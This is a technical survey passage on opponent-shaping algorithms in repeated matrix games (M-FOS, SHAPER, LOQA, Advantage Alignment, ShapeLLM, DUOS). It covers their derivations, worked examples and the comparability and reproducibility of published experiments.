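LOLA, COLA and POLA each include a formula for the opponent's next update in their objective. M-FOS and SHAPER instead train against learning opponents and reinforce the behaviour that earns more reward. LOQA and Advantage Alignment replace the formula with an assumption about how the opponent chooses its actions.

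### The meta-game

M-FOS is short for model-free opponent shaping. "Model-free" means that it learns by trial and error, without a formula for how the other player learns. Lu and colleagues treat the opponent's whole learning process as a game in its own right, the meta-game. One step of the meta-game is a full episode of the original game, followed by both players' updates. Let $\theta_1^t$ and $\theta_2^t$ be the two players' policies in episode $t$. For player 1, the shaper, the parts of the meta-game are:

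- **State:** the two policies from the previous episode, $(\theta_1^{t-1},\theta_2^{t-1})$.
- **Action:** the policy $\theta_1^t$ that player 1 will use in the next episode.
- **Reward:** player 1's payoff in that episode, $V_1(\theta_1^t,\theta_2^t)$.
- **Transition:** player 2's learning rule, which turns $\theta_2^t$ into $\theta_2^{t+1}$.

A neural network called the meta-policy chooses the action. Training looks for the weights $\omega$ of this network that solve

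$$\max_\omega\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}V_1(\theta_1^t,\theta_2^t)\right],\qquad \theta_1^{t+1}\sim\pi_\omega(\cdot\mid\theta_1^t,\theta_2^t),\qquad \theta_2^{t+1}=f(\theta_1^t,\theta_2^t).$$

Here $f$ is player 2's learning rule, and $T$ is 100 in the matrix games. LOLA has to differentiate $f$, but M-FOS only has to run it.

Training has two nested loops. In the inner loop, both players start from random policies, then play and update 100 times while $\omega$ stays fixed. In the outer loop, the training algorithm adjusts $\omega$ to raise the total payoff and starts again with fresh players. Lu and colleagues tried two training algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a genetic algorithm. PPO makes a choice more likely if it turned out better than expected, but limits the size of each change. The genetic algorithm tests 2,048 networks at a time, keeps the best one and adds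 random noise to its weights to produce the next candidates.

Lu and colleagues reported the better of the genetic algorithm and PPO results for each pairing, and the two could differ a lot. Against LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, the genetic algorithm produced a meta-policy that averaged −0.73 per round, while LOLA averaged −2.09. With PPO, the meta-policy averaged −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, close to mutual cooperation.

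In the matrix games, M-FOS takes both players' exact policies from the last episode as input and doesn't need the opponent's payoffs or learning rule. The two policies are enough because every opponent in these experiments updated from the current policies alone. In larger games, M-FOS observes only how the opponent played.

M-FOS must first train over thousands of learning histories with opponents of the same kind, whereas a LOLA learner needs no training before it plays an opponent. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately for different kinds of opponent, so their results don't show how one meta-policy would do against a learner it hadn't trained against.

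### Luring a learner first and exploiting it later

M-FOS adds up payoffs over 100 updates, so it can accept a loss now if the loss makes the opponent more profitable later.

A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can change. With payoffs −1, −3, 0 and −2, suppose that a learner cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. It raises $q$ by 0.1 after each episode against tit-for-tat and lowers it by the same amount after each episode against constant defection. The step sizes are invented, but the directions match a naive learner's gradient. The shaper chooses between the two policies before each episode. Ignoring the opening round, it earns $-2+q$ per round with tit-for-tat and $-2+2q$ with defection.

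Defection always gives the higher payoff in the current episode. A shaper that counted only that episode would defect every time, and the learner would soon stop cooperating. A shaper that compares its payoffs after the learner's next step, as LOLA does, gets $-2+(q+0.1)$ from tit-for-tat and $-2+2(q-0.1)$ from defection, so it prefers defection once $q$ exceeds 0.3. It therefore never gets the learner to cooperate much more than 30% of the time.

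With a long horizon, the best plan is to play tit-for-tat until $q$ reaches 1, and then alternate between defection and tit-for-tat each episode. When the shaper defects against the fully cooperative learner, it earns 0 and $q$ falls to 0.9. When it then plays tit-for-tat, it earns −1.1 and $q$ returns to 1. The shaper averages −0.55, compared with −1 for steady mutual cooperation. The learner averages −2.05, which is less than the −2 it could guarantee by always defecting. Its steps are too small to reach its best reply before the shaper changes policy.

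M-FOS learned much the same strategy. Lu and colleagues describe a run in which it played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and defection. The naive learner's policy oscillated in response.

### The self-play curriculum

In self-play, M-FOS avoids the infinite regress that LOLA leads to, where each learner has to predict the other's predictions. This is because two M-FOS learners are both reinforcement learners in the meta-game, and neither needs a formula for how the other learns.

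When two M-FOS learners play each other, each treats the other's meta-policy as part of a fixed environment, so both are naive learners in the meta-game. The outcome depends on their starting point, as it does for naive learners in the stag hunt.

Lu and colleagues respond by controlling the starting point of training. An M-FOS learner meets a naive learner with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise meets another M-FOS learner. $\lambda$ starts at 1 and falls to 0 slowly enough for the learners to stay close to their best play against the current mixture of opponents. Each therefore learns to shape a naive learner before it meets opponents that can also shape. The idea comes from theories of how players choose among several equilibria by starting from a shared guess about how others behave.

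No theorem guarantees that this route leads to a good equilibrium, but evidence suggests it matters. Lee and colleagues scored self-play on a scale where the worst tournament entrant gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS scored 0.005 after training only against naive learners. The version trained with the curriculum, which did not enter the tournament, scored 1.028. So the M-FOS that exploits naive learners and the M-FOS that cooperates with its copies are different trained networks, though published tables list them under one name.

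### SHAPER: one network instead of two

A policy for a matrix game is a handful of numbers, so a meta-policy can output it directly. In larger games, a policy is a neural network with thousands of weights, so M-FOS instead uses two recurrent networks, which have an internal memory. One plays the game and clears its memory after each episode. The other takes the record of the last episode as input and outputs a list of numbers that adjusts the first network's behaviour throughout the next episode.

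*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* introduced SHAPER, which does both jobs with one recurrent network. The network chooses actions in the game directly, and its memory carries over from one episode to the next. A training run goes as follows:

1. Draw a new opponent and clear SHAPER's memory.
2. Play an episode, let the opponent update, and pass SHAPER's memory on to the next episode.
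3. After the last episode, adjust SHAPER's weights to raise its total payoff over all the episodes.

SHAPER's weights don't change while it faces a given opponent, so it adapts to that opponent only through its memory, which has to store both "history" and "context". History is what has happened so far in the current episode, and a player needs it to reward or punish recent actions. Context is what happened in earlier episodes, which reveals how the opponent is learning. In the matrix games, SHAPER had 1,104 weights and M-FOS had 5,360. SHAPER is formally a special case of M-FOS, so it can't represent anything that M-FOS can't, but the smaller design may be easier to train.

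Matching pennies shows why the memory matters. If a shaper without memory favours heads, the opponent learns to exploit this, and the shaper can't respond until the whole run is over, so its only safe choice is to play heads and tails with equal probability. With two-round episodes, SHAPER averaged 0.5 per round against a naive learner, but 0.0 when the experimenters cleared its memory between episodes. With 100-round episodes, it averaged 0.5 either way, because it can learn enough about the opponent's current policy within one long episode.

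In another test, the experimenters stopped the opponent's learning after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper could then gain nothing by trying to influence that learning, and its best plan was to exploit the frozen policy. SHAPER's average reward was −0.8 when it kept its memory between episodes and −1.25 when the experimenters cleared it.

### LOQA: shaping through the opponent's values

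M-FOS and SHAPER must play through many complete learning histories. *LOQA* (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness; Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by modelling how the opponent acts instead of how it updates. A Q-value is the discounted total payoff a player can expect after taking a particular action in a particular state. In a repeated matrix game, the state can be the outcome of the last round.

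LOQA assumes that player 2 chooses action $b$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\hat\pi_2(b\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q_2(s,b)}}{\sum_{b'}e^{Q_2(s,b')}}.$$

This formula is a softmax, so actions with higher Q-values are more likely and every action has a nonzero probability. Player 2's Q-values depend on how player 1 will respond, so player 1 can change $\hat\pi_2$ by changing its own policy.

In the same prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player one point and gives the other player two. Suppose player 2 ignores the previous round when it chooses. If player 1 ignores it too, cooperation is worth one point less than defection to player 2, and the softmax gives cooperation a probability of 27%. If player 1 instead plays tit-for-tat with $\gamma=0.96$, cooperating also earns player 2 two discounted points in the next round. Cooperation is then worth 0.92 points more than defection, and its predicted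 probability rises to 72%.

To turn this into a learning rule, LOQA uses advantages. The advantage of a pair of actions is

$$A_i(s,a,b)=Q_i(s,a,b)-V_i(s),$$

where $V_i(s)$ is player $i$'s average prospect in state $s$. (Values in this part are discounted sums, without the factor $1-\gamma$.) A positive advantage means that the round went better than average for that player. Writing $A_1(t)$ for player 1's advantage in round $t$, LOQA's gradient is

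$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^tA_1(t)\Big(\nabla_1\log\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)+\nabla_1\log\hat\pi_2(b_t\mid s_t)\Big)\right].$$

The part with $\pi_1$ is an ordinary policy gradient, which makes player 1's successful actions more likely. The part with $\hat\pi_2$ shapes the opponent by changing player 1's policy so that the opponent's own actions that were good for player 1 become more valuable to the opponent.

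LOQA needs the opponent's Q-values, or an estimate of them, but no look-ahead rate or second derivatives. It also assumes that a change in those values changes the opponent's behaviour at once, so it will mispredict an opponent that learns slowly.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA against copies of itself, and mixed in earlier versions for variety. They noticed that after a while, nearly all the games consisted of mutual cooperation, and the policy developed a weakness, becoming less likely to retaliate against defection.

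### Deriving Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced LOQA's shaping term to a product of the two players' advantages. They assume each player learns to maximise its own value and chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_i(s,a)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly values affect choices. At $\beta=0$ a player picks at random, and at a very high $\beta$ it almost always takes the best action.

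The derivation starts from LOQA's shaping term. Under the softmax assumption, $\log\hat\pi_2(b_t\mid s_t)$ is $\beta Q_2(s_t,b_t)$ minus a quantity that depends only on the state. Player 1's advantages average zero in every state, so that quantity has no effect on average. This leaves

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^tA_1(t)\,\nabla_1Q_2(s_t,b_t)\right].$$

Player 1 influences $Q_2(s_t,b_t)$ through what it does in later rounds. (It also influences this value through its action in round $t$ itself, but the derivation leaves that out.) The standard policy-gradient formula, applied to player 2's value and player 1's parameters, gives each later round $k$ a contribution proportional to $A_2(k)\nabla_1\log\pi_1(a_k\mid s_k)$. Each action of player 1 therefore appears once for every earlier round. Collecting these terms gives an ordinary policy gradient in which

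$$A_1^*(t)=A_1(t)+\beta\gamma\,G(t)\,A_2(t),\qquad G(t)=\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_1(k)$$

replaces player 1's usual advantage. $G(t)$ is the discounted sum of player 1's past advantages.

Past advantages appear because a reward can reinforce earlier actions. If player 2 has helped player 1, treating player 2 well now raises the payoff that follows from that help, so player 2 learns to repeat it.

Carrying the discounts through the derivation gives all past rounds the same weight, so the factor $\gamma^{t-k}$ is an addition that makes older rounds count for less. In the version they ran, Duque and colleagues also weighted past rounds equally and divided the sum by $1+t$, which they found worked better.

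Advantage Alignment is easy to add to existing software, because $A_1^*$ can replace the usual advantage in PPO or any similar method. It requires the other player's advantages, and therefore that player's payoffs. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, point out that these are needed only during training, since the trained policy uses only its own observations.

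A single-round game has no past, so $G$ is zero and Advantage Alignment is a naive learner. LOLA, by contrast, pushes towards going straight even in single-round chicken.

### The four sign combinations

Consider the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, and suppose that both players cooperate half the time in every state. The average payoff is 2.25. Nothing a player does affects later rounds, so its advantage is its immediate payoff minus 2.25:

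| Player 1, player 2 | $A_1$ | $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cooperate, defect | −2.25 | 2.75 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2.75 | −2.25 |
| Defect, defect | −1.25 | −1.25 |

Player 1's advantage is positive exactly when player 2 cooperated. At even odds, advantages from before the last round average out, so the average sign of $G$ depends on what player 2 did last. In the same way, $A_2$ is positive exactly when player 1 cooperates. The extra term therefore has these effects on player 1:

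| Player 2's last action | Player 1's action now | $G$ | $A_2$ | Effect on player 1's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | + | + | More likely |
| Cooperate | Defect | + | − | Less likely |
| Defect | Cooperate | − | + | Less likely |
| Defect | Defect | − | − | More likely |

Together these push player 1 towards tit-for-tat, and Duque and colleagues obtained policies close to it in their experiments. This push must still outweigh the immediate gain from defecting. After mutual cooperation, at $\gamma=0.96$, $G$ averages 0.72, and cooperating gives player 2 an average advantage of 1.75. The extra term adds about $1.21\beta$ to the value of cooperating, while player 1's own advantage from cooperating is −0.75. The sum of the two is positive, favouring cooperation, only if $\beta$ is above about 0.62.

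Chicken and the stag hunt have the same pattern of signs when players choose between their two actions at even odds, because a player always does better when the other swerves in chicken or hunts stag in the stag hunt. In chicken, Advantage Alignment then pushes a player to swerve after the other has swerved and to go straight after the other has gone straight. In matching pennies, player 2's advantage averages zero whichever side player 1 shows, so Advantage Alignment produces no push.

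Duque and colleagues state as a theorem that the extra term never moves players away from a Nash equilibrium, because advantages are zero there. This holds for equilibria in which neither player randomises, since every round then goes as expected. Advantage Alignment therefore avoids the drift that LOLA shows in the Tandem game, but it also cannot escape permanent mutual defection. In a mixed equilibrium, a player's advantages are zero only on average over the other player's actions, so the extra term can push players away. This happens in chicken at the equilibrium where both players choose each action with equal probability.

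Some of the method's tendency to cooperate may come from estimation error. In practice, a second network, the critic, estimates the values. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, argue that the critic lags behind while the policies improve, so payoffs exceed its predictions and $G$ is positive on average. The extra term then favours whatever helps the other player, regardless of how that player has behaved. This bias disappears once the critic catches up. But the argument requires rising payoffs. While two learners move towards mutual defection, a lagging critic overestimates payoffs, and the bias should favour whatever harms the other player.

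### Are LOLA and LOQA forms of Advantage Alignment?

Duque and colleagues argue that earlier shaping methods implicitly multiply the players' advantages. They give one theorem about LOQA and another about LOLA, but neither covers M-FOS.

Under the softmax assumption, LOQA's shaping term is the same as Advantage Alignment's, except that it multiplies each past advantage $A_1(k)$ by one minus the predicted probability of the action player 2 took in that round. This factor arises because LOQA differentiates only the Q-value of that action. If the predicted probability was 90%, the round counts for a tenth as much as it does in Advantage Alignment. LOQA's shaping therefore weakens as the opponent becomes more predictable.

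The theorem about LOLA is weaker. It shows that LOLA's update is a policy gradient plus a term made of products of the two players' advantages, weighted by how often each situation occurs. LOLA's products pair different rounds than Advantage Alignment's do, so the two terms are similar but not identical.

The theorem also assumes that the gradients of player 2's log-probabilities, one for each action in each state, are at right angles to one another and have length one. No policy can satisfy this exactly, because the probabilities in a state add up to 1, so raising one lowers another. With two actions, the gradients point in opposite directions.

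Another problem is that the proof expands the term containing $\nabla_1\nabla_2V_1$, which Foerster and colleagues dropped. LOLA's shaping term contains $\nabla_1\nabla_2V_2$ and also combines one player's advantages with the other's, but with the roles reversed. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the two methods are similar than that they are equivalent.

### What each method needs and assumes

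The table below compares the five main methods, drawing partly on Lee and colleagues' account of the information each one requires. They could not reproduce the published results of LOQA or Advantage Alignment. Unlike M-FOS, SHAPER requires only its own record of play. LOQA's requirements are similar to those of Advantage Alignment.

| Method | What it must know about the opponent | How far ahead it looks | What it assumes about the opponent's learning |
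|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Parameters, or a model of its policy fitted to its actions; payoffs; learning rule | One update | The opponent takes a naive gradient step of a known size |
| COLA | Parameters and payoffs | One update by both players at once | The opponent is also a COLA learner, and each predicts the other correctly |
| POLA | Policy, or a model of it fitted to its actions; payoffs; learning rule | One update, which may consist of several gradient steps | The opponent improves its own payoff, with a penalty for changing its policy |
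| M-FOS | Its current policy in matrix games, or only its past play in larger games | 100 updates in the matrix games | No formula, but it must practise against the same kind of learner |
| Advantage Alignment | Payoffs, from which it estimates advantages, during training only | The later rounds of the same episode, and no updates | The opponent prefers actions with higher Q-values and adjusts as those values change |

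## The experiments and how comparable they are

Most of the scores that people quote for these games come from three experiments, by Lu and colleagues, Garcia Segura and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues. The experiments use different payoffs, run for different lengths of time and let the players see different things, so the same pair of algorithms can score differently from one experiment to another.

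### Head-to-head matches with exact values

Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS in matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, but not in the stag hunt. M-FOS, LOLA, a naive learner and a fourth method, M-MAML, all played one another. M-MAML learns a good starting policy in advance and then updates like a naive learner. The other players started from random policies, and each pair updated 100 times. A formula gave the exact values, so the experiments didn't sample any rounds. A player's score was its average over all 100 updates, and each experiment ran ten times.

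The reported settings include a discount factor for the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies but none for chicken. This suggests that chicken was played for only one round, so a player could not reward or punish the other's move.

Each M-FOS score comes from an agent trained specifically against that kind of opponent. In chicken, M-FOS has two scores against LOLA. The second comes from a version that also chooses its opening policy instead of starting with a random one.

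### ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura and colleagues built ShapeLLM to bring the idea behind M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. SHAPER keeps its record of the opponent in a recurrent network's memory, which models like Gemma 2 2B don't have. ShapeLLM puts the record into the prompt instead. Training goes as follows:

1. Each player receives a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and the last round's actions, and answers with a single token, such as C or D. Any other answer costs it a penalty one point below the worst payoff in the game.
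2. After an episode of 20 rounds, the opponent updates with PPO to raise its own payoff.
3. After five episodes, which make up a trial, the shaper updates to raise its total payoff over the whole trial.

The shaper's prompt also contains a running count of the four outcomes since the trial began, for instance one CC, one CD, two DC and three DD. This keeps the prompt short but leaves out the order of events. The count can show that the opponent has cooperated 40 times, but not whether it did so recently.

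The main comparison is of a pair of naive learners with a pair made up of a shaper and a naive learner, so there is no self-play score for ShapeLLM. Each shaping result comes from five random seeds, while the baselines in chicken and the stag hunt use ten seeds. Every run with the same prompt starts from the same pretrained model, so changing the seed affects the randomness in play and training much more than the players' opening behaviour. In every game except the stag hunt, the experimenters varied the opening behaviour by giving the opponent different letters for its actions, which made it initially take the first action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

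The researchers also tuned the shaper separately for each game, and sometimes for each opponent, because results with the default settings varied widely across seeds. One setting, which limits how far PPO can change a policy in one update, was 0.0001 in the main prisoner's dilemma experiment and 0.2 in matching pennies and chicken. The results are good evidence that one language model can shape another after such tuning, but weak evidence about how often shaping would happen without tuning.

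### The tournament and DUOS

Lee and colleagues ran a separate round robin for each of the four games. Each round robin included seven methods, except the prisoner's dilemma, which had nine. In a "lifetime", a pair of players starts from fresh policies and plays 50 matches of 20 rounds. Players that learn by updating do so after each match. Each pair of trained networks plays 128 lifetimes.

DUOS, M-FOS, SHAPER, the naive learner, LOLA and POLA were tested in all four games. The versions of LOLA and POLA used learn a model of the opponent's policy from the opponent's actions. The other algorithms tested were a version of M-FOS that sees only past play; COALA-PG, which, like SHAPER, acts based on its own history; and Reciprocator, which shapes its opponent through rewards tied to the opponent's returns.

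DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping) uses a small recurrent network to update a player's policy after each match. The network's inputs are how often each state came up, how often the opponent took the first action there, how likely the player was to do the same, and what the player earned. It outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each state, and DUOS adds these numbers to the log-odds of the player's policy. Lee and colleagues trained the network on lifetimes of 100 matches. They added random noise to its outputs and reinforced the changes that led to higher payoffs later in the lifetime, which avoids differentiating through the opponent's learning. The opponents were copies of DUOS (40% of the training weight), naive learners (40%) and players that almost always took the same action (20%). In six further rounds of training, they developed opponents to do well against the current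 rule and added them to the mix. The rule stays fixed during the tournament.

When DUOS trained against a copy of itself, both copies received credit for the average of their payoffs. Each change in the rule was therefore evaluated with both players using it, which makes cooperation between copies much easier to learn. M-FOS's self-play curriculum lacks this advantage because it trains two separate learners, each on its own reward.

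M-FOS and SHAPER trained only against naive learners and were then tested against every opponent in this tournament. The M-FOS score against LOLA therefore measures how well a policy performs against an unfamiliar opponent, while the corresponding score from Lu and colleagues measures how well M-FOS performs after training against LOLA. DUOS was also at a disadvantage in chicken and the stag hunt, where it used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma.

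### The payoffs are not interchangeable

The table lists the row player's payoffs for the top row of the matrix, then the bottom row. Matching pennies is identical in all three experiments.

| | Lu and colleagues | Garcia Segura and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1, −3, 0, −2 | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 3, 0, 5, 1 |
| Chicken | 0, −1, 1, −100 | 2, 1, 3, −5 | 3, 1, 4, 0 |
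| Going straight pays if the other driver swerves | over 99% of the time | over 86% of the time | over 50% of the time |
| Length of a match | Endless, with discounting (prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies) | 20 rounds | 20 rounds |
| Score | Average over 100 updates | Average over 100 games after training | Average over 50 matches |

The three versions of chicken differ greatly in how harmful a crash is. In all three, going straight instead of swerving raises a driver's payoff by 1 if the other driver swerves. If the other driver goes straight, it lowers the payoff by 99 in the first version, 6 in the second and 1 in the third. A shaper that refuses to swerve therefore risks far more in the first version, and its opponent has a much stronger reason to swerve.

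The prisoner's dilemmas are more alike, but tit-for-tat deters defection more strongly in some than in others. With the first set of payoffs, a player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in the next. The gain and loss are 1 and 3 with the second set, and 2 and 3 with the third, as worked out earlier.

The scores also cover different parts of the learning process. Lu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues count every match, including the early ones in which a shaper may sacrifice payoff to lure its opponent. Garcia Segura and colleagues score the players only after training, so their results leave out any payoff the shaper sacrificed during training.

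### Which methods have results in which games

In the table below, "tournament only" marks a result that comes only from Lee and colleagues, and a dash means that none of the papers discussed so far reports a result.

| Method | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tournament only |
| COLA | Yes, a single round | Yes | Yes | – |
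| POLA | Tournament only | Yes | Tournament only | Tournament only |
| M-FOS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tournament only |
| SHAPER | Yes | Yes | Tournament only | Tournament only |
| LOQA | – | Yes, but reproduction failed | – | – |
| Advantage Alignment | – | Yes, but reproduction failed | – | – |
| ShapeLLM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DUOS | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the prisoner's dilemma rule | Yes, with the prisoner's dilemma rule |

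COLA was tested less widely than its row suggests. Willi and colleagues trained both players with the same method in every experiment, so their results don't show whether COLA can steer a naive learner. The tournament also didn't include COLA.

Of the four games, Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment only in the prisoner's dilemma. Their other experiments use larger games. The prisoner's dilemma lasted 16 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9, and the players used recurrent policies that remember the whole game. A plot shows how often the trained players cooperate after each outcome, averaged over ten seeds. Their behavior resembles tit-for-tat, but the plot doesn't show payoffs against a naive learner or any other shaper.

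Zhao and colleagues tested POLA in the prisoner's dilemma. Its results in the other games come from the tournament, and they apply to POLA only as far as the tournament version represents it. That version builds on outer POLA, and Lee and colleagues rescaled its step sizes to suit each game's payoffs.

### What the failed reproductions mean

Before letting a method into the tournament, Lee and colleagues checked their version of it against its original paper. They wrote down each check and its conditions for passing before running it, except for a follow-up test of COALA-PG. Setting the conditions in advance matters because they also invented DUOS, and leaving out a strong rival would have helped its ranking.

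The results for LOLA and POLA closely matched the published ones. M-FOS passed in the prisoner's dilemma, scoring −0.48 per round compared with a published −0.51. In matching pennies, where the published score was 0.20, M-FOS scored only 0.134 with the learning rate listed in the original paper, but 0.194 with the rate in the paper's code, which is ten times higher. The check in chicken was lenient, since M-FOS only had to outscore a naive learner. There was no published stag hunt score for comparison.

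SHAPER failed its check in the prisoner's dilemma but not in matching pennies. Its inventors had trained it on 100 episodes of 100 rounds, far more than the tournament's 50 matches of 20 rounds. A network trained in the long format earned 3.63 per round in that format and 2.67 in the short one. Lee and colleagues required a network trained in the short format to recover half of that difference by earning 3.15. It averaged 2.97, and only one of three seeds passed. They entered SHAPER anyway and flagged the result, so its score in the prisoner's dilemma may understate what the method can do.

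LOQA and Advantage Alignment did not take part because they failed outright to reproduce their published results. LOQA had to produce its published policy on two of three seeds to pass, but did so on one with the settings in its paper and none with the settings in its released code. Advantage Alignment has no released code for its prisoner's dilemma experiment, and its loss function from other environments did not reproduce the result. Lee and colleagues then rebuilt the method on top of LOQA's code. The Advantage Alignment paper doesn't list its payoffs, so they tried three seeds with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2 and three with 1.5 added to each payoff, but all six runs failed.

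Chance could explain part of the LOQA result, since a method that works two times in three would still succeed at most once in three seeds about 26% of the time. It is a poor explanation for the Advantage Alignment result, because a method with the same success rate would fail six times in a row only about once in 700 attempts. But all six runs used the same program, so a mistake in it could have affected every run. That program was based on LOQA's code, so a single fault could also explain both methods' failures.

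The missing payoffs may also matter. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the players' incentives or true advantages, but it does change the errors of a critic that hasn't yet learned the values. Advantage Alignment multiplies the critic's estimates together, so it might behave differently with a third set of payoffs than it did with the two that Lee and colleagues tried.

Reciprocator's results are a good reason not to read too much into a failed reproduction. The method failed on all eight seeds when Lee and colleagues followed the formula in its paper, and passed on all eight when they used its released code. Without that code, they would have had to exclude a method that works. The failures of LOQA and Advantage Alignment are evidence that outsiders can't reproduce the published results from the published material alone. They are much weaker evidence that the original experiments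 were wrong, and they have no bearing on the larger games in which Duque and colleagues also tested Advantage Alignment.

### What each player can see

The tournament gives some algorithms more information than others. M-FOS and the naive learner receive the opponent's policy after every match (or a memory-one approximation, if the opponent has a longer memory). DUOS has access only to the last match and its own payoff matrix. Reciprocator gets the most help, with the opponent's policy and payoffs as well as 2,048 unscored practice matches before each update.

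LOLA's situation changes most between experiments. Lu and colleagues gave it the opponent's exact policy. In the tournament, it has the opponent's payoffs but must estimate the policy from 20 rounds of play. A memory-one policy has four states after the opening round, so LOLA gets about five observations of each per match. If the opponent cooperates half the time in a given state, an estimate from five observations has a standard error of 22 percentage points. LOLA keeps its model between matches, which averages out some of this noise, but it makes only one small correction after each match and may lag behind an opponent that changes quickly. A poor tournament score for LOLA could therefore come from the estimate rather than the shaping rule.

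The term "naive learner" also covers quite different players. In the two experiments with memory-one policies, the naive learner computes its exact gradient from the opponent's policy, so it has more information than some of the shapers it faces. The naive learner of Garcia Segura and colleagues is a language model that learns only from the rounds it has played.

### How fast the naive learner moves

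The naive learner's step size affects how easily a shaper can steer it. In the tournament, the step size is 1 when applied to the discounted sum of payoffs, or 25 when applied to the per-round average. To see how large this is, suppose that both players choose at random in every state of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. Each of the four states after the opening round has a discounted weight of 0.24. Defecting there earns 1.5 more than cooperating, and at even odds the probability of cooperation changes by 0.25 for each unit of log-odds. The step is therefore

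$$25\times0.24\times0.25\times1.5=2.25,$$

and one update cuts the naive learner's cooperation from 50% to about 10%. With the payoffs that Lu and colleagues used, defecting earns only 1 more, so the same step size leaves cooperation at about 18%.

Lee and colleagues first trained DUOS against naive learners with a step size of 3 on the per-round average. In this example, that step size would lower cooperation only to 43%. Later in training, the step sizes ranged from 1 to 10, so DUOS had never trained against a naive learner as fast as the one in the tournament. DUOS changes its own log-odds by at most 1 per match.

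M-FOS had a similar mismatch in matching pennies, where it trained against a naive learner whose step size was a tenth of the tournament's. LOLA's look-ahead rate equaled the naive learner's actual step size in every game. POLA's rate matched it only in the prisoner's dilemma and was too high in the other three games, at 2.5 in matching pennies and 1.25 in chicken and the stag hunt.

In the language-model experiments, the naive learner's learning rate was ten times the shaper's in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, but in matching pennies the shaper's rate was 2.4 times the naive learner's. The naive learner also updated five times for each update of the shaper.

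### Scoring by reward instead of margin

An entrant's tournament score is its average reward per round, weighting each opponent equally and excluding self-play. The margin over the opponent doesn't count. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that wins by 2.10 to 1.30 therefore scores less than one that draws at 3 each, and DUOS came first in that game despite losing six of its eight pairings. In matching pennies, reward and margin give the same ranking, because a player's reward is always half its margin.

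With equal weighting, a player's score depends on which other players enter. Naive learners account for only one eighth of DUOS's score in the prisoner's dilemma, so exploiting them isn't enough to win. In chicken, Lee and colleagues added SHAPER after computing the first scores, and DUOS dropped from first to third. A player can also raise its own score but fall in rank if it yields to opponents who then score even more.

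To compare games, Lee and colleagues rescale each game's scores to run from 0 to 1, as they do for self-play. This magnifies differences in games where the entrants score similarly. The best and worst entrants are 0.91 points per round apart in the stag hunt, 0.64 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.32 in matching pennies and 0.22 in chicken. A rescaled lead of 0.5 therefore equals almost half a point per round in the stag hunt but only about a tenth of a point in chicken.

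A shaper's reward also has to be compared with the baseline of two naive learners, which the tournament reports only on a similar scale from 0 to 1. The original payoffs can still be estimated. In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive pair's 0.031 corresponds to about 1.1 points per round, if the worst self-play pair defected in nearly every round. In chicken, its 0.848 corresponds to about 2.5, if the worst pair crashed in nearly every round. The stag hunt scores give only a lower limit, derived from the fact that no pair can average more than 4.

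| Average for two naive learners | Lu and colleagues | Garcia Segura and colleagues | Lee and colleagues (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1.98 | 1.00 | About 1.1 |
| Chicken | 0 | 2.00 | About 2.5 |
| Stag hunt | – | 1.30 | At least 2.5 |

The stag hunt baselines differ widely, even though hunting stag together gives each player 4 points in both experiments. The language models nearly always settled on hare, while many of the pairs that started from random policies must have learned to hunt stag on their own. A shaper that gets its partner to hunt stag every time therefore gains 2.7 points over the baseline in the language model experiment, but at most 1.5 in the other.

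## Matching pennies: any gain is the other player's loss

In every round of matching pennies, one player wins exactly what the other loses. Two naive learners average zero each, so if a shaper earns $g$ more than that baseline,

$$V_1+V_2=0,$$

$$V_1=0+g\quad\Rightarrow\quad V_2=0-g.$$

In matching pennies, shaping can only move payoff from one player to the other. A player who averages a payoff of $g$ per round wins a fraction $(1+g)/2$ of the rounds, so an average of 0.20 means winning 60% of them.

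The other player can guarantee an average payoff of zero against any opponent by choosing heads with probability one half in every round, regardless of what happened before. A naive learner can still lose steadily, because its update moves it towards whichever side would have done better against the opponent's last policy, even if its own policy already guaranteed that average.

### How a shaper stays one step ahead

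A simplified game shows how this happens. The shaper wins when the coins match, and the learner has a single probability of playing heads, which starts at 50%. After an episode in which the shaper showed only one side, the learner changes this probability by 20 percentage points.

1. The shaper plays heads for a whole episode. It averages 0, because nobody can profit from a fair coin. The learner wants the coins to differ, so it cuts its probability of heads to 30%.
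2. The shaper plays tails for a whole episode. It wins 70% of the rounds and averages 0.4. The learner now raises its probability of heads, which returns to 50%.

Repeating these two steps earns the shaper 0.2 per round for as long as the game lasts. The shaper loses nothing by setting the bait in the first step.

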